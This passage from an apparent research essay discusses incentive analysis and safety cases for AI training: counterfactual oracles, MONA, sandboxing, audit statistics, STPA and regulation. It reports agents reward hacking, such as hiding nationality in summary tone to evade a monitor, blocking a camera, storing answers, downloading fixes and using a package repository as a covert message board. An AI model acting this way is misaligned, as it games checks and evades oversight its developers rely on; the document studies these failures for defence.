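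Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle, which works as follows:

1. The oracle gives an answer $o$ to a question about some measurable quantity $F$, such as a company's profit.
2. Occasionally, a random event $E$ erases the answer before anyone sees it.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
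4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the true value of $F$ and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is therefore

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, a score whose average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of $F$. The oracle's best answer is $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the value to expect if nobody reads the answer. No path runs from the answer through a reader to the reward, because the oracle earns nothing whenever there is a reader.

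Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. Suppose a company would have made 6 without a published prediction. Publishing a prediction of 6 raises its profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published answers would predict 10.5, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$, while the counterfactual oracle predicts 6. In the experiment, the counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones.

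So its answers are wrong whenever readers' reactions affect the outcome, which makes it a poor forecaster of share prices. This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can then prevent from coming true.

The coverage assumption is that an erased answer affects nothing except its own score. The designer doesn't need to know how investors react to forecasts, but does need to know every way an erased answer could leak out or manipulate the automated scorer. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer depends on how they will react to the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking the question again, which is easy to enforce in one laboratory but much harder when many people can use similar systems.

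Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible reaction. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of officials who impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. If distancing always works, no single forecast can be right, because a high one prevents the cases and a low one allows them. A forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is right whatever the officials do. But the designer has to list every reaction through which a forecast can affect the outcome. Another problem, identified in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), is that the oracle can influence which action people take by misreporting some of the conditional forecasts.

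### Ignoring effects that run through a delicate variable

A recommender can't do its job unless people see its recommendations, so its influence on them can't be removed entirely. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) leave the system's influence in place but stop some of it from counting towards the reward. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and a system could easily do harm by changing it on purpose. A person's political beliefs are one example.

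The method has four steps:

1. The designer divides the environment into a delicate part, $Z$, and everything else.
2. The designer chooses a default action, $\bar{a}$, and estimates how $Z$ would have developed after it.
3. For each action $a$ that the system might take, the software calculates the reward as if $Z$ had developed in the default way while everything else responded to $a$.
4. Training increases this calculated reward, $U_{Z_{\bar{a}},\,a}$, instead of the ordinary one.

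This is the same kind of nested counterfactual that defines an instrumental control incentive. In the invented example of the political posts, if the default leaves users calm, the calculated rewards are 3 clicks for political posts and 4 for apolitical ones. The system therefore shows apolitical posts, even though political ones would have earned 6 clicks by making users angry. Rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks is a special case in which $Z$ stays at its starting value.

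The designer doesn't have to decide which opinions users ought to hold, or list the ways a system could change them. An inaccurate estimate of how $Z$ would have developed may make the system perform worse, but the incentive is still gone as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the system's actions.

The coverage assumption is that the list of delicate variables is complete. If a designer marks opinions as delicate but never thinks of mood, the system keeps its incentive to change users' moods. Farquhar and colleagues also note that it is hard to decide what is delicate, which is partly a moral question, and to draw the causal graph when it is "unclear how to carve up reality". For effects over more than one time step, experiments alone can't determine the calculated reward, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

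Safety also requires what they call stability, meaning that actions not aimed at the delicate variable are unlikely to damage it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Their own test environment, a news recommender simulation built by Krueger and colleagues, was not stable. The new objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but preferences still drifted. They drifted even under random recommendations, because simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. If real users behave this way, a recommender will change their preferences even if it has no incentive to.

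### Approving each step instead of rewarding the outcome

MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the reward that follows it. Under MONA, it gets credit only for

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually happens next. The agent can still learn to follow long plans, but only plans whose steps look good to the overseer.

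Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three small tasks, giving both the same rewards.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write ten tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | Write one trivial test ten times, then code that passes only that | Write varied tests, and code that does better on held-out tests |
| Summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary | Write neutral summaries and ignore nationality |
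| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera with a box, then push in both boxes | Push in one box |

In the loan task's invented data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the agent described a Welsh teacher's finances as "a very low debt-to-income ratio" and an otherwise identical English teacher's as "leaving very little disposable income". A monitor that penalised references to nationality didn't catch this. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its results.

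*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original released data, that ordinary training on a neural-network version of the camera task ended with a 91.5% reward-hacking rate, compared with 0.0% for MONA.

With MONA, the designer doesn't have to foresee the hacks, and the overseer doesn't have to recognise them. The coverage assumption is that later outcomes don't feed back into the approval, and it is easy to break. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish the loan decision and used the result as approval. The agent learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected decisions again. Using a prediction market for approval could cause the same failure, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high score. A developer who trains several MONA agents and keeps the one with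 the best outcomes would also break the assumption, because that selection is an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues studied.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected test outputs. The designer can limit the damage by making steps smaller, but Farquhar and colleagues don't know how small the steps would need to be for an agent far more capable than people. They also have no useful evidence on how MONA works with several agents. They tried it on a pair of bidders in repeated auctions, but ordinary training didn't produce lasting collusion either, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

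A MONA agent will almost always get less measured reward than an ordinary one, and would struggle to discover a move as surprising as AlphaGo's. How much performance it loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy when the overseer's approval is perfect. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with a learned classifier. His best run showed no reward hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original used about a million, so the agent had probably learned too little either to do the task or to hack it. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

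In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems they had then, and to improve monitoring first. They expected MONA to become worthwhile once agents could find hacks that monitors miss.

### Keeping the answers and the network out of reach

Restricting the environment removes arrows that lead from the agent's commands, without changing the objective. Zarov and colleagues started by assuming that Avalon-M1-Mini's agents would use any capability they could reach. Because the agents had administrator rights in the sandbox, the designers decided to trust nothing inside it.

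They kept reference answers on a separate server and copied hidden tests into the sandbox only when grading began. That server also checked whether anyone had replaced the programming tools or the graded inputs. To do this, it used timestamps of each file's last change, which the agents could not reset. Where an environment needed the network, a proxy outside the sandbox refused every request that the rules didn't specifically allow. Some environments had to download software during setup, so they started with looser rules, then switched to stricter ones and closed all existing connections before the agent's first command.

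A designer who confines the system to a sandbox needn't give every file inside it its own node in the model. The coverage assumption then applies to the sandbox's boundary, so the model must include everything that can cross the boundary, and the software that enforces it must work. Zarov and colleagues trust only the sandbox's kernel, the environment server and outside services such as the proxy. Even a short list like this can include a component that doesn't restrict agents as intended. OpenAI found that agents had used the package repository meant to limit their internet access as a message board.

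### Patching a symptom or securing a property

The compiler task in Avalon-M1-Mini's training shows how hard it can be to tell whether a restriction has removed a path. One agent's table of stored answers matched all 518 altered test programs, because the alterations changed only names and spacing, which the table ignored. The agent had made the table by running gcc, a working compiler that was in the sandbox because the agents' own compilers needed parts of it.

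Zarov and colleagues then tried a different kind of alteration, writing constants in other ways, adding unnecessary brackets and inserting statements that do nothing. The table now failed to recognise 98.6% of the programs, but these alterations defeat only this particular table. An agent can still earn reward from stored answers, because it could undo many of the new alterations by simplifying each program before looking it up, just as the first agent had undone changes to names and spacing.

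The designers wanted a compiler to earn reward only by compiling programs it had not seen. Zarov and colleagues call generating new programs for every build the "complete fix", because a table can't contain the output of a program that didn't exist when the agent made the table. The designer then no longer has to guess how the next table will work, but must still ensure that the generated programs are varied and hard to predict. Otherwise, an agent could store answers to the generator's templates.

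Testing an agent's compiler on new programs ensures only that it can handle programs the agent hasn't seen. Another agent's compiler produced programs that called gcc to do the work, which would succeed on new programs too. To block this, the designers need a second property, that the agent's compiler does its own compiling. Zarov and colleagues check this for compilers written in Rust before running anything. They reject any compiler that can start another program, and they apply the same check to the programs it produces. Someone still has to think of each property, but there are far fewer of them than there are tricks an agent could use.

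### What a closed environment leaves out

Restricting an environment makes it easier to analyse but less like the places where people will use the system. Farquhar and colleagues think well-understood environments suit games and structured tasks, but not general-purpose agents, which developers intend for the open world.

Some tasks need network access. An agent that trains machine-learning models may have to download software and existing models. Blocking these downloads would make it less capable, but allowing them means that some of the modelling has to be done after all. Zarov and colleagues found that a public registry for the Go programming language would supply any later version of the project an agent was supposed to fix, and that copies under other owners' names carried the same versions. They had to put rules refusing the project and its copies ahead of the rule allowing the registry.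 The network can be treated as one node with one arrow to remove only if all access is blocked, because allowing even one useful site requires finding out what else that site offers.

Developers can also build imitations of outside services. For office tasks, Xiaomi made local copies of business software that reproduce the originals' operations, data changes and error messages, according to *MiMo-V2.6*. Each rollout starts from the same state and never touches a real service. This is certain to remove some incentives, because training can't reward the agent for exploiting a flaw that the imitation lacks. But developers also can't learn from the imitation whether the agent would exploit that flaw in the real service.

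Closing an environment can also discourage useful behaviour. Xiaomi blocked its coding agents from looking up published fixes, but a customer with a broken program would often be glad if the agent found one.

### Do the conclusions survive release?

Releasing a system from a closed environment adds many arrows to the diagram, and any of them could overturn a finding of "no incentive". If the analysis shows that a coding agent had no incentive to contact outside computers while training in a sandbox, that conclusion applies only to the sandbox. The agent may have that incentive once it has a browser, even if its objective is similar. A finding that an incentive exists is more likely to hold outside the sandbox, because a path that was present inside will often still be present.

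Restrictions built into the objective can outlast those built into the environment, such as a sandbox's, which end at release. A counterfactual oracle gets no reward from influencing its readers, however many it has, provided that erased answers stay hidden. MONA's restriction is also part of the reward rule, so it can continue in an open environment if the overseer can still judge each step.

If the developer stops training the system after release, nothing reinforces the use of a new channel, but a reward-seeker may still use it on the first day. If the developer instead keeps training on users' ratings, the reward depends on real people, and the earlier analysis no longer describes how the system is rewarded.

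Skills, at least, carry over to unfamiliar settings. Xiaomi trained its models on coding tasks using four simple harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) and tested them on three that they had not seen in training. The average success rate on the unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%. This is encouraging for developers who want to train a model in a closed environment and sell it for use elsewhere. It also means that an agent can enter an open-ended environment with most of its abilities but without the restrictions that made its training easy to analyse.

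A developer can test part of this gap before release. Zarov and colleagues' proxy has a setting that lets requests through but records the ones it would have refused. A developer could open one channel at a time to a trained agent, preferably one that leads to an imitation of the real service, and see whether the agent uses it. This would show only how the agent, as it was on the day of the test, treats channels that someone thought to open.

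## Can a partial incentive analysis support a safety case?

A partial incentive analysis can support a safety case, but it can rarely establish the main claim by itself. It can give a developer good reasons to change a design or prefer one to another. A finding of "no incentive" is only as reliable as the assumption that the analysis covered the relevant cases, and a long search that finds no exploits is weaker evidence for that assumption than it seems.

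### What a safety case contains

The UK's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Other industries adopted them after accidents made people doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- the scope, which describes the system, its setting and the assumptions under which the case holds
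- the objectives, which define "safe enough"
- the arguments, a set of claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives
- the evidence for those claims, such as test results and expert reviews

In their sketch of a case for a widely available model, the developer must show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in the tools and prompts people use with the model. If progress exceeds that margin, the developer must write a new case. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

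Earlier the same year, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, had proposed a procedure for writing one. The developer describes the system and its setting, lists the unacceptable outcomes, justifies any assumptions about the setting and divides the system into parts. The developer then argues that neither a single part nor a combination of parts is likely to cause any of those outcomes. There are four main kinds of argument:

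| Argument | Claim |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting |
| Control | The system could not cause the outcome with the safeguards in place |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the outcome but would not |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe |

An incentive analysis supports a trustworthiness argument if it shows that a system would gain nothing from a harmful act, and a control argument if it shows that a designer has closed a channel.

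Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics in other industries think safety cases create a false sense of assurance. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

### Most cases start too late for incentive analysis

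Published work on safety cases for advanced AI mostly deals with finished models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, some developers have begun to explore documentation inspired by safety cases to assess their safeguards.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, object that this leaves out most of what makes a safety case convincing. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because the test planes didn't crash. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover the system from development to retirement. They also note that *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, left open how far current training methods give models an incentive to deceive. An incentive analysis before training is one way to start answering that question.

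The definition of a safety case allows work on one to start before training. Buhl and colleagues mention the decision to begin a training run as a possible use, and the definition in UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* covers a "training or deployment context".

### A sample argument

Suppose a developer plans to train a coding agent in sandboxes that install software from a shared package repository. The developer wants to show that the agent is unlikely to break into another organisation's computers during the run, and argues as follows:

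1. In the causal model, no path runs from the agent's commands through an outside computer to the reward.
2. The model contains every channel that matters to this claim.
3. Training follows incentives closely enough that an agent with no incentive to break into outside computers is unlikely to do so.
4. The agent is therefore unlikely to break into an outside computer during the run.

Premise 1 is the easiest to support, because a reviewer can quickly repeat the path check. But the premise only covers the diagram, which may not match the system. A reviewer should ask whether the analyst drew the arrows from the running software or from the design documents, since a barrier described in the documents may never have been switched on.

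Premise 2 is the coverage assumption. A developer who believed in spring 2026 that a package repository kept agents isolated could have made this argument, and the Hugging Face attack would have proved it wrong. The premise is easier to defend for one named harm, such as break-ins, than for harms in general, because a claim about break-ins depends only on what can cross the sandbox's boundary.

Premise 3 fails if something other than this run's reward causes the harm, such as an existing habit or a false belief about the grader. Before training, the only behavioural evidence comes from earlier models, and models facing the same incentive have behaved very differently from one another. The premise needs rechecking at each checkpoint, so the safety case can't be complete when training starts.

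Some invented numbers show which premise matters most. Let $H$ be the harm and $C$ the event that the model covers every relevant channel. Then

$$P(H) = P(C)\,P(H \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(H \mid \text{not } C).$$

Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in the coverage assumption. If it holds, habits and false beliefs still give a 1% chance of harm. If it fails, the chance is 20%. The total chance of harm is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 2.9\%$, and more than two thirds of it comes from the possibility of a missing channel. Raising confidence in coverage to 99% lowers the total to about 1.2%, most of which comes from premise 3.

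Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe. In the improved case, the chance of a missing channel alone contributes 0.2%. To meet such a threshold, the developer needs either far more confidence in the diagram than most open-ended environments allow, or further safeguards that work even if the diagram is wrong.

### Changing a design takes less evidence than clearing it

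An incentive found in an incomplete diagram is reason enough to change the design, as long as the arrows on its path are real. If the agent would never have used the path, the developer has lost only the time and resources spent on the change, which may be small. For instance, giving each agent a read-only copy of a repository takes some storage and engineering time.

A finding of "no incentive" rules out an incentive in the design only if the coverage assumption holds. A list that simply marks each variable "incentive" or "no incentive" would not show reviewers that only the "no incentive" findings depend on this assumption.

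Comparing two designs takes less evidence than showing that one is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes comparative arguments among the types that AI safety cases use. Suppose design B is design A without the agent's access to the grading server. Removing an arrow from the diagram can't create a path, so B's diagram admits no instrumental control incentive that A's doesn't. This holds however many channels the developer has missed, provided that the change to the real system only removes arrows. Installing a proxy, by contrast, adds a component that agents may be able to use.

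Even then, B may not be safer in practice. After the developer closes one exploit, training may reinforce another existing one, as it did when agents lost access to a project's history and downloaded the fix instead. The comparison shows that B creates no new exploits, but the developer would have to train both designs, or at least attack both, to learn how often agents use the remaining ones.

### Deterrence depends on coverage too

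Clymer and colleagues use the term "incentive argument" for a different idea. The developer leaves the harmful route open but makes it likely enough that monitors will catch the system for an attempt not to be worthwhile. If monitors catch an attempt with probability $q$, the system should behave as long as

$$U_{\text{default}} > (1-q)\,U_{\text{harm}} + q\,U_{\text{caught}},$$

where the three values of $U$ are what the system expects from behaving acceptably, from succeeding at the harm and from failing because monitors caught it.

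In their example, a system receives a reward of 0.9 for its default, honest behaviour, at most 1 for anything else, and 0 if monitors catch it. Because honest behaviour already earns nearly the maximum, monitors need to catch only a little over 10% of attempts to remove the incentive to cheat. Coding agents often have a much stronger incentive. In OpenSWE, for example, downloading the answer was associated with an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 otherwise. If those averages were an agent's real options, and detection reduced the reward to zero, monitors would have to catch more than 91% of downloads.

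The value of $q$ must also reflect the system's best available strategy. If monitors catch 95% of attempts on every channel in the diagram, but the system knows of a channel that nobody monitors, then $q$ is zero. An unlisted channel therefore invalidates a deterrence argument as easily as a finding of "no incentive".

Clymer and colleagues rate the maximum strength of such arguments as weak to moderate, mainly because it is hard to justify assumptions about what an AI system wants. An incentive analysis before training faces a similar problem in premise 3, where the developer has to assume that the reward will shape what the system does.

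### What is an empty search worth?

A developer will often defend the coverage assumption by reporting that attackers tried to exploit the environment and failed. Suppose that an attacking agent makes 1,000 attempts without success. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this result is

$$(1-p)^{1000}.$$

This equals 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is a 95% upper bound on the attacker's success rate. For large numbers of attempts, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

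A 0.3% bound offers little reassurance given the size of a training run. If the attacker finds a route once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 90% chance of missing it in 1,000 attempts. A policy with the same success rate would find the route about 2.5 times on average in a training step of 25,000 rollouts, roughly the size of Xiaomi's.

| Attempts without success | 95% upper bound on success rate | Uses per 25,000 rollouts at that bound | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 route |
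|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 738 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 75 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 7.5 | 37% |
| 75,000 | 0.0040% | 1.0 | 0.06% |

To show with 95% confidence that a policy would use an exploit less than once per training run on average, an auditor needs about three times as many clean attempts as the run has rollouts, as in the last row. Few developers would pay for an audit three times the size of the training run.

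With the same figures, a clean audit should change a reviewer's opinion only slightly. Suppose the reviewer initially thought there was a 50% chance that a route existed which each attempt had a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding. After 1,000 clean attempts, that probability falls to 47.5%.

Spreading the attempts over many tasks weakens the evidence about each one. After three clean attempts on a task, the upper bound on the success rate for that task is still 63%. If tasks share a grader, attempts on one provide some evidence about the others, but a flaw in a single task's tests may be detectable only in the three attempts on that task.

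### When the policy outgrows the tester

All of these figures rest on the assumptions that the attempts are independent and that the attacker is as good as the policy. But repeated attempts by one model draw on the same knowledge and habits. If these lead the first attempt to omit a strategy, such as leaving messages in a package repository, the thousandth will probably omit it too.

Training also changes the policy's success rate. An attacker that completes the three-step password exploit once in a million attempts has a 93% chance of never succeeding in 75,000 attempts. If training then produces a policy that takes each of the three steps one time in ten, its success rate will be 0.1%, or about 25 successes in a training step of 25,000 rollouts. The audit's upper bound of 0.004% was correct for the attacker but not for this policy.

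Clymer and colleagues recognise this problem. Their inability and control arguments both require a red team (the people and tools attacking the system on the developer's behalf) that is "sufficiently competitive" with the system at finding harmful strategies. The red team knows about the countermeasures, can try its attacks repeatedly and can use AI assistance. These advantages may make it competitive with a moderately capable system, but Clymer and colleagues doubt that a developer could justify claiming this for a system able to produce superhuman plans for evading control.

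A safety case could address part of the problem in its scope, much as Buhl and colleagues include a margin for better tools. The developer could plant known exploits in a separate set of environments and measure how many the attacker and each policy checkpoint find. Once the policy finds more than the attacker, the developer should treat the earlier search as out of date and repeat it with a stronger attacker. This would show the developer when to stop relying on the claim that the environment was safe before training, though it wouldn't justify that claim.

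### Estimating what the searchers missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by capturing and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate undiscovered bugs. If two independent teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

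$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws, so about 5 should remain.

The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose the environment contains 100 flaws, of which 30 are easy to find and 70 are too subtle for either team. The teams could still find 20 and 15 of the easy ones, with 10 in common. The estimate would still be 30, omitting the other 70 because neither team found any of them.

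Rajan's audit of coding tasks shows how the problem could arise in practice. Three runs with the same model each found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, and together they found 35 different ones. If every hackable task had the same chance of discovery in each run, these figures would imply a total of about 35, almost all of them already found. But the runs shared the model's blind spots, so the estimate covers only the flaws that the model could find. The same would be true of repeated runs with the weaker model in that audit.

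Capture-recapture is therefore more useful for warning a developer than for reassuring one. If the two teams had found only 2 flaws in common, the estimate would have been 150, a clear sign that the search was far from finished. A large overlap could mean that few flaws remain or that the teams think alike. Developers can make it less likely that the teams think alike by using very different searchers, such as engineers reading the grader's code, automated permission checks and AI agents from several companies.

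### How nuclear engineers handle what they left out

Nuclear engineers have worked with incomplete models for decades. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the events that could start an accident, trace what might follow from each and estimate the probabilities. NUREG-1855, guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers, uncertainty about how to model a process, and completeness uncertainty, which concerns risks the model leaves out.

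The guidance treats known omissions differently from unknown ones. For a known omission, engineers can often use a bounding analysis, in which they assume the worst plausible contribution and check whether it would change the decision. A developer who has no time to model every public software registry could assume that an agent can get any file from any of them, and check whether the agent could then reach the grader's answers. If it couldn't, the developer can leave out the details of the registries.

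Engineers can't calculate a bound for a risk that nobody has thought of, so they rely on safety margins, monitoring and defence in depth (several layers of protection) so that one missed event isn't enough to cause a disaster. Clymer and colleagues propose the same approach for AI systems, with several models watching one another, but they warn that failures may be correlated.

Safeguards can fail together if they share a weakness. In 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to material around some cables. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back one another up, because their cables ran close together. Similarly, many separate sandboxes give less protection than they appear to if they all use one repository.

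If two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, and the rest are independent, both fail together about once in 900. Even an incomplete incentive analysis can help identify such causes, because a diagram that includes the barriers will show which components they share.

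*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts these methods to AI and replaces precise probabilities with broad likelihood bands. The bands allow for poor estimates of the listed harmful pathways, but they can't account for a pathway missing from the list. The framework also includes tools for finding more hazards, which address that problem more directly.

### Looking for hazards with STPA

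System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, starts from the accidents that engineers want to prevent. The analyst draws the system's controllers, including people and organisations, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive. The analyst then considers four ways each command could lead to a hazard. The table applies these four ways to a controller that blocks a sandbox's network requests.

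| What could go wrong | Possible hazard |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't block when it should | The package repository fetches an outside file for the agent |
| The controller blocks when it shouldn't | A security monitor can't send an alert |
| The controller blocks too late | The agent runs a command before the rules take effect |
| The controller stops blocking too soon | The rules disappear when the sandbox restarts |

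Finally, the analyst works out how each hazard could come about. These prompts make it harder to stop at the first causes that come to mind. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case for controlling an AI agent and concluded that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

STPA and incentive analysis would work well together. STPA can help an analyst see that the repository belongs in the diagram, and the analyst can then use the path criterion to check whether an agent might gain reward by influencing it. STPA also covers accidents that bring the agent no reward. But its prompts apply only to the controllers and commands the analyst has drawn, so the analyst can still overlook a component missing from the drawing.

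Deciding what counts as an accident is harder for AI than for aircraft. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane that could crash. People agree much less about when a chatbot's influence becomes manipulation.

### Could a proof replace the search?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI systems with three extra components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of absolute certainty.

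Proofs are attractive mainly because they can cover every case in the model, including rare ones that testing misses. If the world model contains a route that an agent would find once in 10,000 attempts, a correct proof must account for it, whereas 1,000 tests would probably miss it. A proof can also cover any policy that training might produce. For example, a proof that no command can write to a repository holds whether the agent is weak or strong, so it still applies if the policy becomes more capable than the tester. The approach also requires developers to write down assumptions that a conventional test leaves unstated.

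Critics doubt that anyone can supply a good enough world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to formal symbols, and that we lack models of the physical world detailed enough for strong guarantees about it. Shortly before the proposal appeared, Clymer and colleagues had called formal proofs among the most conservative arguments for safety, but thought the weakest point would be showing that a proof's assumptions apply to the real world. They knew of no formal property that would give a complete argument for an AI system's trustworthiness.

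Supporters can reply that a world model may include uncertainty, and that software can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup system when the two differ. This works well against errors that can be detected early. It offers less protection when an agent's single use of a channel missing from the model has serious results, or when its use of that channel leaves the monitored variables unchanged.

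The operating-system kernel seL4 shows what such a proof can and can't do. In 2013, its developers published a proof that the kernel can stop information from flowing between programs that are meant to be separate. The proof excludes timing channels, in which information leaks through how long an operation takes, because the formal model does not represent time. The paper states this exclusion openly, and the result is still very useful.

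For an agent's training environment, a proof about the sandbox's boundary looks more practical than a guarantee about the agent's effects on the internet. A developer could prove that one agent's commands never change what another agent reads through the repository. This would support the coverage assumption for that channel better than any number of tests that found no such influence. The safety case would still need evidence that the agents share nothing else.

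### Does anyone have to analyse incentives before training?

The main AI rules in the EU, California and New York don't require an incentive analysis before training. They mostly require assessments before release or when a company uses a model internally.

In the EU, developers can sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment at least before placing a model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise says that developers must follow the process for major deployment decisions.

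The code places lighter requirements on development. Signatories must test their models at "trigger points" throughout the life cycle, and may define these by development stage or computing power used. But a developer who tests a model just before reinforcement learning will learn about the existing model, not the reward it is about to be trained on. Signatories may proceed with development only if the risks are acceptable. An incentive analysis could help justify that decision, although none of the code's ten commitments requires one.

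When signatories report why they consider a model's risks acceptable, the code also requires them to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer relying on "no incentive" could apply this to the coverage assumption by listing the discovery of an unmodelled channel as one such condition, and would then have to update the report if someone found one. The code includes techniques that give quantitative safety guarantees among its examples of safety measures, but doesn't require them.

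California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing a model, but it does not specify a review before training. The law also does not define extensive internal use, so it is unclear whether running an agent for millions of rollouts during its own training would count.

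New York's RAISE Act requires the same kind of framework, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains, and enforcement begins in January 2027. Before developing a model in New York, large developers must also file a statement with the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The statement does not have to describe the planned training.

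According to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, all three sets of rules require reports on the risks of internal use. The guide points out that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A report on internal use could catch some dangers that a review before release would miss, but the model would already have been trained.

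Companies' own safety policies may go further than the law. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies rely heavily on capability thresholds, which a developer checks by testing a model. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. In 2025, Mylius found that the leading companies did not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards; a detailed analysis of training incentives would have been one example. Versions from 2026 may differ, because SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year.

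If a large developer promises in its published framework to analyse incentives before every training run, that promise may become enforceable. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and New York's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation when a company doesn't follow its own framework. But neither law specifies how complete the causal diagram would have to be.
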